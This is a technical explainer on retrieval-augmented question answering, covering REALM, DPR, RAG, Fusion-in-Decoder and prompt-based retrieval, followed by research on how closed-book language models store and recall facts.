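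At the start of training, an untrained retriever returns unrelated passages, so the reader learns to ignore them. Once the passages no longer affect its predictions, the weights *r*(*z*) fall to about zero and the retriever cannot improve. To avoid this cold-start problem, Guu and colleagues first trained the retriever on ORQA's inverse cloze task and initialized the reader from BERT.

### Keeping the index up to date

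REALM keeps updating its passage encoder during pretraining, whereas ORQA fixes its encoder after the inverse cloze task. Each training step makes REALM's 13 million stored passage vectors slightly out of date, but re-encoding every passage after each step would be far too slow.

REALM runs a trainer and an index builder in parallel. The trainer sends a copy of its current weights to the index builder, which encodes all the passages into a new index while training continues. When the new index is ready, the trainer switches to it and sends a fresh copy of the weights. Each cycle takes about 500 training steps.

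Between index refreshes, REALM uses the old vectors only to choose candidate passages. It then re-encodes those few passages with the current weights and uses the new vectors to compute their retrieval probabilities and the gradient. An out-of-date index can cause REALM to miss a good passage, but it does not distort the scores of the passages REALM does find.

Pretraining took 200,000 steps of 512 sentences each on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and the researchers encoded passages across 16 TPUs. At one refresh per 500 steps, the index builder would have produced about 400 indexes and encoded more than 5 billion passages, whereas DPR encodes its 21 million passages once.

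### Which parts made the difference?

Guu and colleagues changed or removed parts of this training one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows the results on the Natural Questions development set, in percent. The last column gives the share of questions whose answer appeared in the first five retrieved passages before the model was trained on any questions.

| Version | Exact match | Answer in first five passages |
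|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| REALM's retriever, with the reader reset to BERT | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| REALM's reader, with the retriever reset to the inverse cloze task | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| Both reset (ORQA) | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Hiding random stretches of text | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Hiding random tokens | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Index refreshed 30 times less often | 28.7 | 15.1 |

Most of REALM's 6.9-point improvement over ORQA came from the retriever, which gained 6.1 points when paired with an ordinary BERT reader. REALM's reader gained 4 points even with ORQA's retriever, so some of what REALM learns in pretraining ends up in the reader's weights, either as facts or as a better way of using passages. The two gains overlap, since they add up to more than the 6.9 points gained by using both components together.

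When REALM hid random tokens, it scored only one point higher than ORQA, so almost all the benefit of this compute-intensive stage depended on the choice of words to hide. When REALM refreshed its index only about once every 15,000 steps, it scored below ORQA, which skips this stage.

On the test set, ORQA scored 33.3 and REALM scored 39.2, with the same settings for training on questions. REALM's score rose to 40.4 when the sentences with hidden words came from news articles instead of Wikipedia. The passages still came from Wikipedia, so the method evidently doesn't need sentences and passages from the same source.

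How much the retriever gains from training on hidden names depends on how well it worked beforehand. In *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Sachan, Patwary and colleagues (2021) repeated both stages with their own software, DPR's passages and a T5 reader. Their retriever found the answer in its first five passages for 32.3% of the Natural Questions test set after the inverse cloze task, and for 41.7% after training on hidden names. This gain of 9 points is smaller than the 25 Guu and colleagues found, mostly because the inverse cloze task alone worked much better for Sachan's team. One reason may be that the team used vectors of 768 numbers, while ORQA used 128.

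### Training on questions

In the last stage, fine-tuning, a question replaces the incomplete sentence and its answer replaces the hidden word. The reader now marks the answer in one of five retrieved passages, as ORQA's reader does, instead of predicting words for a blank.

REALM rebuilds its index once at the start of fine-tuning, then freezes both the index and the passage encoder. The question encoder and the reader continue to train, so the retriever can still change which passages it returns for a question, but only by moving the question's vector. Guu and colleagues froze the passage side for simplicity and noted that further refreshes might improve the results.

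Training the question encoder alone improves retrieval considerably. Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM*, fine-tuned REALM once with the entire retriever fixed and once with a trainable question encoder. The first ten passages contained the answer for 59.6% of development questions with the fixed retriever and 69.5% with the trainable question encoder.

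Sachan and colleagues tested the step that Guu and colleagues had left open by taking a retriever already trained on labelled pairs and training it further on questions and answers with REALM's weighted sum. Top-5 accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 72.1% to 73.7% when training updated only the question encoder, and to 75.0% when it also updated the passage encoder. Karpukhin and colleagues had seen no benefit from joint training with a fixed passage encoder, so the outcome seems to depend on how the training is set up.

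### How much do labelled passages add?

DPR's labelled pairs provide a more direct signal. In the pyramid example, a label would mark the passage that mentions the pyramidion as right, regardless of the reader's prediction. DPR's loss would then raise that passage's score with a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, compared with REALM's 0.44. Guu and colleagues show that the two methods become identical in the extreme case where one passage makes the right word certain and every other passage makes it impossible. Otherwise, REALM spreads the credit according to how much each passage helped the reader. It can credit several good passages for one sentence, but its training signal is poor when the reader is weak.

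Sachan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the same 21 million passages. The table gives top-20 accuracy on the test sets, in percent.

| Training of the retriever | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's pretraining only | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Inverse cloze task | 50.6 | 57.5 |
| Inverse cloze task, then hidden names | 59.8 | 68.2 |
| Labelled pairs | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Inverse cloze task, then labelled pairs | 81.8 | 81.7 |
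| Inverse cloze task, hidden names, then labelled pairs | 82.1 | 81.8 |

The retriever trained on hidden names, without any questions, came close to BM25 on Natural Questions, where BM25 scored 59.1 in the original DPR experiments and 62.9 in the replication. Training on labelled pairs raised the retriever's score much further. It also made the compute-intensive hidden-name stage nearly redundant, since that stage added only 0.3 points on Natural Questions when the retriever had already been trained on the inverse cloze task and all the labelled pairs.

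With only small fractions of the labelled Natural Questions training data, however, retrievers that had trained on hidden names did clearly better than those that had trained only on the inverse cloze task. The advantage disappeared at about 40% of the data. Karpukhin and colleagues had already written that extra pretraining was probably most useful for small training sets.

However, this comparison makes labelled passages look more important than they are for a complete system. The retriever that scored 59.8 had never been trained on questions, but REALM trains on them during fine-tuning. It uses the answers as a rough substitute for passage labels, treating any of the top 5,000 passages as correct if it contains the answer. A passage can contain the answer without supporting it, though. For a question about which president supported the creation of the US Environmental Protection Agency,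 REALM retrieved a passage on Richard Nixon's electoral strategy in the southern states, which names him but doesn't mention the agency.

Balachandran and colleagues tested whether human labels would help REALM. Using its existing pretrained weights, they first found that the original fine-tuning had been too limited. It ran on one machine with a 12-gigabyte GPU, one question at a time, with an approximate search and five passages for the reader. Switching to an exact search, batches of 16 questions and ten passages raised exact match on the Natural Questions test set from 39.4, in their own reproduction of REALM, to 42.8. Adding the passages that annotators had marked as containing the answer raised it only to 43.2. With 100 passages for the reader at test time, it reached 44.8.

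REALM had therefore been undertrained in fine-tuning, and its original score understated what the method could do. DPR scored 41.5 with its best setting and 40.8 when its reader received ten passages, the same number as the retuned REALM's reader. REALM's passages are longer, so its reader had more text. Even so, the retuned REALM scored higher than DPR before REALM had used any labelled passages.

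The retriever contributed little to this gain. On the development set, the share of questions with the answer in the first ten passages rose only from 68.8% to 69.5%. Most of the improvement probably came from a better-trained reader that also received more passages. The reader had plenty of room to improve, since in the original setup the five passages contained the answer for about 63% of the development questions, but REALM answered only 36% correctly.

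Sachan and colleagues describe the original DPR as undertrained as well, but their improvement on it was small. With longer training and rescaled retrieval scores, their version reached a top-20 accuracy of 79.0%, up from the 78.4% that Karpukhin and colleagues reported.

### Later versions of the idea

Researchers still use REALM's weighted sum, but rebuilding a large index is still slow. In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) needed six hours on four A100 GPUs to rebuild an index of 24 million Wikipedia passages. Rebuilding it every 100 steps in a 20,000-step run would have taken 50 days. Rebuilding it every 2,000 to 5,000 steps brought only marginal gains, so they kept the passage encoder fixed in their main experiments.

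Rebuilding the index for a collection of 68,000 passages took less than two minutes, so it could be refreshed every 100 training steps. The retriever then ranked the right passage first for 49.4% of the questions, compared with 40.4% when the passage encoder was fixed.

Other recent systems avoid the rebuilding altogether. *CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compresses each document into a few vectors once and leaves them unchanged. It then trains the question encoder together with the model that writes the answer, using only the loss on the answer's words and no labels for relevant documents.

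*Revela* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not use an index during training. It splits documents into short pieces and groups them into batches of 16. When a language model predicts the next word of one piece, it can draw on the other 15, each weighted by the retriever's similarity score. The retriever learns which pieces help with the prediction, much as REALM's does. On a set of code retrieval tests, Revela scored 2.8 points higher than E5-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter retriever trained on labelled pairs, although the largest Revela model has 3 billion parameters.

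## How is an answer made from the retrieved passages?

The reader turns the retrieved passages into an answer. DPR's reader copies a stretch of text from one passage. RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder, another system from 2020, generate the answer instead, and they differ in how they combine the passages.

### Copying words from a passage

DPR's reader is a BERT network, separate from the two encoders. It processes the question together with one passage at a time and produces a vector for every token, including the special marker at the start. In training it also learns a start vector, an end vector and a selection vector. The dot products of the start vector with the tokens' vectors give each token a probability of being the first in the answer, and the end vector does the same for the last. The score of the span from token *s* to token *t* in passage *i* is the product of the two:

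$$\text{score}_i(s,t)=P_{\text{start},i}(s)\times P_{\text{end},i}(t)$$

The selection vector gives each passage a probability of being the right one. The reader outputs the best span from the passage with the highest probability.

Karpukhin and colleagues trained the reader on one right passage and 23 wrong ones per question, all from the retriever's top 100. The loss is lower when the reader selects the right passage and marks any occurrence of the answer in it. The selection step works like a reranker and can correct the retriever's order.

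The reader takes its answer from the passage with the highest selection probability and does not add up the probabilities of passages that give the same answer. Suppose one passage has a selection probability of 0.4 and its best span is "1947", while two others have 0.3 each and their best span is "1948". The reader answers "1947", even though the two passages with "1948" have a combined probability of 0.6.

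The reader also can't give an answer that isn't written in one of the passages. If the passages state only that a painter died in 1910 at the age of 70, it can mark "1910" or "70", but it can't give the year of birth.

### Writing an answer from one passage at a time

RAG keeps DPR's retriever and replaces the reader with BART, an encoder-decoder model with 406 million weights. The encoder turns the input text into vectors. The decoder writes the output one token at a time, at each step giving every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the encoder's vectors and the tokens written so far.

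For each retrieved passage *z*, RAG joins the passage to the question *x* and runs BART on the combined text. Five passages therefore lead to five sets of probabilities, and Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of merging them. RAG-Sequence works out the probability of the whole answer *y* with each passage and then takes a weighted average:

$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

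RAG-Token takes the average at every token and then multiplies the results:

$$p_{\text{Token}}(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

In both formulas, *p*(*z*|*x*) is the passage's retrieval probability, which RAG computes from DPR's dot products, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th of the answer's *N* tokens. The sums cover only the retrieved passages. RAG-Sequence uses the same weighted sum as REALM, but with a written answer in place of the hidden word.

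The order of adding and multiplying matters when different passages support different parts of an answer. Take two passages with a weight of 0.5 each and an answer of two tokens. With the first passage, BART gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the second, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then

$$p_{\text{Sequence}}=0.5\,(0.9\times0.1)+0.5\,(0.1\times0.9)=0.09$$

$$p_{\text{Token}}=(0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1)\times(0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.9)=0.25$$

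RAG-Token can take an answer's first token from one passage and its second from another, whereas RAG-Sequence favours answers that a single passage supports from start to finish. With two equally weighted passages, if one gives the first token 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the other does the reverse, RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.09. If one passage instead gives both tokens 0.9 and the other gives both 0.1, that probability rises to 0.41. RAG-Token gives 0.25 in both cases, so it can't distinguish an answer that one passage fully supports from one pieced together out of two.

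Combining passages is useful when the output contains several facts. When RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage supplied *The Sun Also Rises* and another *A Farewell to Arms*. RAG-Token did better than RAG-Sequence at writing such clues. On Natural Questions, where most answers are a single name or date, RAG-Sequence scored slightly higher, with 44.5 to RAG-Token's 44.1.

RAG-Token is also simpler to run, because it merges the passages' probabilities at each step and can then generate text in the ordinary way. For RAG-Sequence, BART first writes candidate answers from each passage separately. The system then scores every candidate with every passage and adds up the results, which takes many extra runs of BART when the outputs are long. Lewis and colleagues' shortcut gives a candidate zero probability with any passage that did not produce it.

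### What RAG trains and what it freezes

RAG starts from DPR's encoders, which were already trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages. Further training uses only questions and answers. It adjusts BART and the question encoder to make the right answer more probable, while the passage encoder and the index stay frozen, as in REALM's fine-tuning.

Lewis and colleagues tested how much the retriever contributes by replacing it with BM25 in one experiment and freezing the question encoder in another. They trained BART in every case. The table shows exact match scores on the Natural Questions development set.

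| Retriever | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| DPR, frozen | 41.2 | 37.8 |
| DPR, with the question encoder trained further | 44.0 | 43.5 |

RAG-Sequence scored 12.2 points higher with the trained retriever than with BM25. DPR's original encoders accounted for 9.4 of those points, and training the question encoder as part of RAG added the other 2.8. The same training added 5.7 points to RAG-Token. Karpukhin and colleagues had found no gain from a similar kind of joint training, but their reader copied spans from the passages.

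BM25 did slightly better than the trained retriever on one task, checking claims against Wikipedia (75.1% vs. 74.5%). Lewis and colleagues suggest that word matching suits these claims because they mostly concern particular people, places and things.

Joint training can also fail, as it did in early tests of RAG on story writing. The retriever began to return the same passages for every input, BART learned to generate text without using them, and RAG did no better than BART alone. This resembles REALM's cold-start problem, except that RAG began with a good retriever. Lewis and colleagues think that story writing may require less factual knowledge, or that long outputs may give the retriever a weaker training signal.

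### Reading many passages together

In both versions of RAG, BART processes one passage at a time, and RAG merges only the probabilities from the separate runs. Fusion-in-Decoder, introduced in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020), combines the passages inside the network. It uses T5, which, like BART, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with its title and the question. The system then joins the resulting vectors into one long list, and the decoder attends to the whole list as it writes a single answer. A single token of the answer can therefore draw on information from several passages.

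Fusion-in-Decoder does not use the retrieval scores when it generates an answer. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out that the order of the passages makes no difference either, because the encoder has no information about a passage's position in the list. The drawback of not using the scores is that the loss on the answer can't adjust them. Izacard and Grave used the passages that DPR or BM25 returned and left joint training of the retriever and reader for later work.

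Encoding the passages separately reduces computation because each encoder layer in a network like T5 compares every token of its input with every other. Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens. At the maximum length, encoding them as a single input of 25,000 tokens would take 625 million comparisons per layer, while encoding them separately takes 6.25 million. Doubling the number of passages doubles the comparisons with separate encoding but would quadruple them with a single input.

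Accuracy also rises with the number of passages. Increasing the number from 10 to 100 raised exact match by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 points on TriviaQA. According to Izacard and Grave, most readers that copy spans do best with 10 to 20 passages. DPR's reader did best with 50 passages on Natural Questions, but hardly better than with 10.

More passages help partly because they are more likely to include the answer. On the Natural Questions test set, DPR's top-100 accuracy is 85.4%, 7 points above its top-20 accuracy. But DPR's own reader gained little from more passages, which supports Izacard and Grave's view that a decoder with access to all the passages is better at combining evidence. The retriever still matters a great deal. The 770-million-weight version scored 51.4 on the test set with DPR's passages and 44.1 with BM25's.

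Training with 100 passages per question is slow. Izacard and Grave needed 425 GPU-hours to train a model this way, and it scored 46.5 on the Natural Questions development set. A model trained with five passages and tested with 100 scored 37.8, but another 1,000 training steps with 100 passages raised its score to 45.0. By starting with fewer passages and finishing with 100, they reached 46.0 in 147 GPU-hours.

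The decoder takes up most of the time needed to answer a question, although the encoder does about six times as much arithmetic. *FiDO* (de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) traced this to memory. For every token it writes, the decoder has to load stored vectors for all the tokens of all the passages, and it does so little arithmetic with them that the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. The researchers removed attention to the passages from five of every six decoder layers and made the stored vectors much smaller, which together made answering about seven times faster. They could then use a far larger decoder, which raised exact match on the Natural Questions development set from 46.3 to 48.2 and increased the time per question only from 14.4 to 15.8 milliseconds.

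It is less clear that Fusion-in-Decoder's accuracy comes from writing the answer. *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) kept a reader that marks answer spans in the passages, but let its encoder exchange information between passages. It beat the best previous system on Natural Questions by 2.5 points, with a quarter of the weights and about a third of the time to answer. Combining passages inside the network may therefore matter more than choosing words freely.

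### Looking text up and writing freely are separate choices

The REALM paper contrasts "retrieval-based" systems, which find documents and extract an answer from them, with "generation-based" systems, which write an answer from the question alone. This distinction fit the systems the paper compared, but it combines two choices. One is what a system can consult when it answers, and the other is whether it copies the answer or writes it. RAG retrieves passages, as retrieval-based systems do, but writes its answers, as generation-based systems do.

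| | Copies the answer | Writes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up passages | DrQA, ORQA, REALM, DPR | RAG, Fusion-in-Decoder |
| Uses only its weights | No passage to copy from | Closed-book T5 |

In pretraining, REALM chooses the hidden word from BERT's whole vocabulary, so the word need not appear in any retrieved passage. It starts copying spans from the passages only at fine-tuning.

A system can also answer questions without a reader. Karpukhin and colleagues mention a 2019 system by Seo and colleagues that stores a vector for every candidate answer phrase and retrieves the answer directly.

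Researchers can test the effect of retrieval by keeping the form of the answer fixed. Lewis and colleagues compared RAG, which writes with BART, to a BART model fine-tuned without passages. Human evaluators looked at 452 pairs of quiz clues written by the two models and judged RAG's more factual in 42.7% of cases and BART's in 7.1%. In deciding whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it, RAG was right 72.5% of the time and BART 64.0%. Since the form of the answer was the same, the passages are the likely reason for the improvement.

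The effect of writing an answer rather than copying a span is harder to isolate. RAG scored 3 points higher than DPR on Natural Questions with a similar retriever, but its generator, BART, is also almost four times the size of DPR's reader. Writing clearly allows a wider range of tasks, such as labeling a claim as false or composing a quiz clue, which a reader that copies spans can't do.

### Passages in the prompt

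Most current language models have only a decoder, and software usually gives them the retrieved passages in the prompt, before the question. The model then writes the answer as a continuation of the prompt.

This works even with models that were not trained to use retrieved passages. In *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA models the top two passages from DPR without changing the models' weights. The table shows the exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

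| Model | Question only | With two passages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 10.3 | 28.0 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 12.0 | 31.0 |
| LLaMA, 33 billion weights | 13.7 | 32.3 |

The smallest model scored twice as high with passages as the largest did without them. The same model is closed-book in the first column and open-book in the second, so the label now describes the input rather than the network.

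Fine-tuning still helps, but training the retriever and language model together seems to add little over training them separately. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested small retrievers with language models of 7 and 8 billion weights. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, exact match averaged 10.3 without fine-tuning. It rose to 29.3 when the researchers fine-tuned the two models separately, and to 29.1 and 29.5 when they trained them together with the RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token formulas. Separate training took 27 hours instead of 49 but, unlike the RAG formulas, it needs labelled passages for the retriever. Nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning the language model. Part of it may be because the model learned to give short answers, which score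 better on exact match.

A long prompt requires the extra computation that Fusion-in-Decoder avoided, because each token attends to all the tokens before it, including those in other passages. Several recent methods therefore reuse designs from 2020. *RA-DIT* (2023) gives LLaMA one prompt per passage and averages the predictions, weighted by retrieval score, as RAG does. *You Need an Encoder for Native Position-Independent Caching* (2026) adds an encoder that processes each document separately, much like Fusion-in-Decoder's.

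*Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Corallo and Papotti, 2026) describes a method similar to RAG-Token. The system processes each passage in advance and stores the result. At each step, it scores the possible next tokens separately with each passage, taking into account the passage's relevance and what the model would predict without it. It then writes the token with the highest score from any passage, whereas RAG-Token averages across passages. With 90 documents per question, a Llama model with 8 billion weights correctly answered 85% of a set of questions from Natural Questions, compared with 79% when all the documents were in one prompt. In one test, the wait for the first token fell from 25.5 seconds to 0.14 seconds.

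However, the stored results take up a lot of space. Corallo and Papotti needed 11 gigabytes for 1,222 short passages. At that rate, DPR's 21 million passages would take about 190 terabytes.

Giving a model more passages in its prompt doesn't always improve its answers. In tests from *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy kept improving up to five documents with BM25, but peaked at one or two with the strongest retriever. According to the paper, this is because a good retriever usually puts the right document first, so the others mostly add noise.

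One good passage is not enough to answer a question that depends on several facts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to answer questions and cite the lines that support each answer. One set of questions needed two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. The retriever found at least one of the necessary passages far more often than it found all of them. With realistic numbers of retrieved passages, the missing ones limited accuracy more than the models' reading did. This result comes from a pilot of only 50 questions.

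Banerjee and colleagues also found that cutting documents into passages removes information, such as the author and title, that may be needed to match a question to the right document. DPR preserves some of this information by putting the article's title before each passage.

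## How does a model answer a question with no documents?

To answer a question correctly, a closed-book model must have stored the fact in its weights during training and be able to recall it from the question alone. The T5 experiments of 2020 measured storage and recall together, as a single score on test questions. Later researchers looked inside the networks and began to test the two separately.

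### How T5 learned to answer

In pretraining, T5 fills gaps in text from web pages. Some gaps call for a fact, such as the date of Roosevelt's birth, but many don't. In another example from Roberts and colleagues, the words "peaches are" are missing from a sentence about an orchard in Georgia.

During both fine-tuning and testing, T5 receives only the question, after a short task label. At test time, it outputs the most probable token at each step. If it correctly states a fact that no training question covered, it either learned the fact in pretraining or guessed.

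The table gives exact match scores for four sizes of T5. The TriviaQA scores are from the official test set, whose answers are not public.

| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| 11 billion, with salient span masking | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

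Each step up in size multiplies the number of weights by a little under four and adds about 7 points on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, the whole fiftyfold increase in weights adds only 6.7 points.

For the model in the last row, the researchers continued pretraining for 100,000 steps with salient span masking, REALM's practice of hiding names and dates. This added 10.4 points on TriviaQA, more than increasing the model's size from 3 to 11 billion weights did. The extra training used sentences from Wikipedia, so the choice of text may account for part of the gain.

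The original T5 was also pretrained on labelled tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. To check whether these tasks mattered, Roberts and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of T5 pretrained only on unlabelled text. The largest scored 52.5 on TriviaQA, slightly more than the original's 50.1, so T5's answers don't depend on the labelled tasks.

A closed-book model doesn't have to search a collection or process long passages, but Roberts and colleagues acknowledged several drawbacks. Only their largest models came close to the best open-book systems, and models of that size take a lot of computing power to run. Open-book systems usually indicate which text they used, while T5 stores its knowledge across its weights in a way that nobody can explain. When T5's confidence is low, it produces a realistic-looking invention. For example, when asked what the Ghost of Christmas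 Present sprinkles from his torch, it answered "confetti" (the reference answer is "warmth"). Fine-tuning probably encourages this, because every training question comes with an answer and T5 isn't trained to decline.

"How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?" points out that pretraining trains T5 to predict words missing from a text, but doesn't guarantee that it learns any particular fact. There is also no direct way to update or remove a fact afterwards.

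### What happens inside the network

T5, BERT and the GPT models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of the weights.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that a feed-forward part works rather like a lookup table. Leaving out a constant term, its output for a token's vector *x* is

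$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_{i}\max(0,\;x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The vectors *k<sub>i</sub>* (keys) and *v<sub>i</sub>* (values) are weights the model learned in training. The dot product measures how well *x* matches each key, just as DPR's dot product measures how well a question matches a passage. Each positive match adds the corresponding value to the output in proportion to its strength, and negative matches count as zero. In one illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value makes "while" more likely as the next word.

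The researchers studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched each key most strongly and asked experts to look for patterns. The experts found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often responded to a subject, such as television shows.

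These patterns are much broader than single facts. A typical input also activates hundreds of keys per layer, and the feed-forward part blends their values. In at least 68% of cases, the word that a layer favoured most was not the top word of any single value. DPR, by contrast, returns a few passages that a person can read and check.

To find out which parts of a model matter for a particular fact, researchers interfere with the computation and see whether the answer changes. One method scrambles the subject of a sentence and then restores the original vectors one place at a time. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), scrambling the subject of "The Space Needle is in the city of" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

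Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied this method to 1,000 statements in a 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. Scrambling the subject lowered the probability of the right word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, the one for the subject's last token at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests suggested that the feed-forward modules around that layer and token were involved in recalling the fact.

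In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the order of the steps a model takes to complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it should complete with "Apple". They studied GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using only prompts that the model completed correctly.

1. The early feed-forward parts add many associations to the vector of the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the words closest to this vector include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".
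2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention from the last token picks out the association that fits the relation.

The evidence for this order comes from blocking attention. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by as much as 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35 to 45%. The weights of the attention parts also often contained links between subjects and answers, so the feed-forward parts are not the only store of facts.

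Wrong answers are often of the right kind, and Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a likely reason in *Summing Up the Facts*. Some attention heads respond to the relation in a question and hardly at all to its subject. For a question about a company's owner, such heads would make the names of plausible owners more probable, whichever company the question named. If the company's name contributes little to the output, the model may answer with one of those owners. Preliminary results suggested that these heads respond more to the subject in larger models.

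Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that it is simplistic and misleading to think each fact sits in a particular layer. They tested two models of 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 2,000 prompts each. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced Merkel's vectors at some layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

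Nearly every fact needed more than one layer, but the necessary layers were not always consecutive. Qwen could skip at least one layer in between for 79% of the facts and Llama for 33%. For about 80% of the facts in each model, the researchers also found a second set of layers that worked, usually a longer and deeper one. They don't know whether the model ever uses these backups in normal operation.

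These results may explain why Hase and colleagues found that the place where tests locate a fact in a model is often not the best place to edit it. If recall takes several steps, changing any necessary step can change the answer, whether or not the fact is stored there.

In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the request for a fact from the fact itself. They asked a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and 36 layers questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and examined the vector at the end of the question. A signal identifying the country in the question was present from the first layer. The continent emerged gradually, with the vector favouring the right one for 70% of the questions at layer 21, 97% at layer 28 and all of them at layer 33.

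Changing the country signal had a clear effect on the answers only from layer 28 on. When the researchers reversed the signal at layer 32 so that it pointed to a second country, the model switched to that country's continent on 15 of 96 questions. Replacing the entire vector switched the answer on all 96. The signal can evidently steer recall, but by layer 32 the vector also carries much other information that keeps the answer from changing. Deleting the signal weakened the right answers but didn't switch any.

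The late layers that Wei and colleagues found are compatible with the early ones that Hochman and colleagues found, because the two studies followed different parts of the question. Hochman and colleagues followed the subject's own tokens, while Wei and colleagues followed the end of the question, where the model prepares its answer. The layers that mattered also differed between models. In related tests on questions naming two countries, a Gemma model partly resembled Qwen, but a Llama model had no sustained range of layers where the request signal mattered. All three models were small, with 3 or 4 billion weights, and most of the tests concerned countries and continents.

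### Stored facts that a question does not bring out

A model may have memorised a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) showed this with BART in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* They trained it further on a small set of Wikipedia passages. To check what it had memorised, they hid the parts of those passages that answered questions and had BART restore them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about some of the passages and tested it on questions about the others.

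After training on 160 passages, BART restored 72.6% of the hidden answers but answered only 6.5% of the test questions correctly, as judged by people. Without that training it answered 4.3% correctly, so memorising the text had hardly helped. For example, one passage contained the words "Southern California, often abbreviated SoCal", but when asked for the abbreviation, BART answered "Southern California".

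The model did better when the researchers trained it to write out the relevant passage before the answer. It then answered "SoCal", and its accuracy on the test questions rose to 20.4%. This is similar to retrieval, except that the passage comes from the model's own weights.

BART is a small model and could memorise very little. When Wang and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 passages, it restored only 4% of the hidden answers. Current models store far more, but they still can't recall everything they store.

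*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured that gap in 13 models, using more than 4 million responses to questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The title contrasts facts a model never stored with facts it stored but can't reach.

The researchers couldn't inspect the weights of most of the models, which are closed to outsiders, so they inferred from the models' responses which facts were stored. They gave the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, about 116 words on average, and had it complete the sentence. In a second version, a question replaced the unfinished sentence. Neither version included the answer. The model responded eight times to each version, and the researchers counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either one were correct.

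A fact must pass a harder test to count as known. The model answers four questions about it without the Wikipedia text, and more than half of its responses to each question must be correct. Two questions follow the order of the original text and two reverse it. For example, one question might be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and another "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

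GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking first, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them.

The definitions widen this gap because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as unknown after one failure. If a model passed each of the four questions 90% of the time, independently, it would pass all four only 66% of the time. But the definitions don't create the whole gap, since GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded on questions in the original order and 74% on reverse questions.

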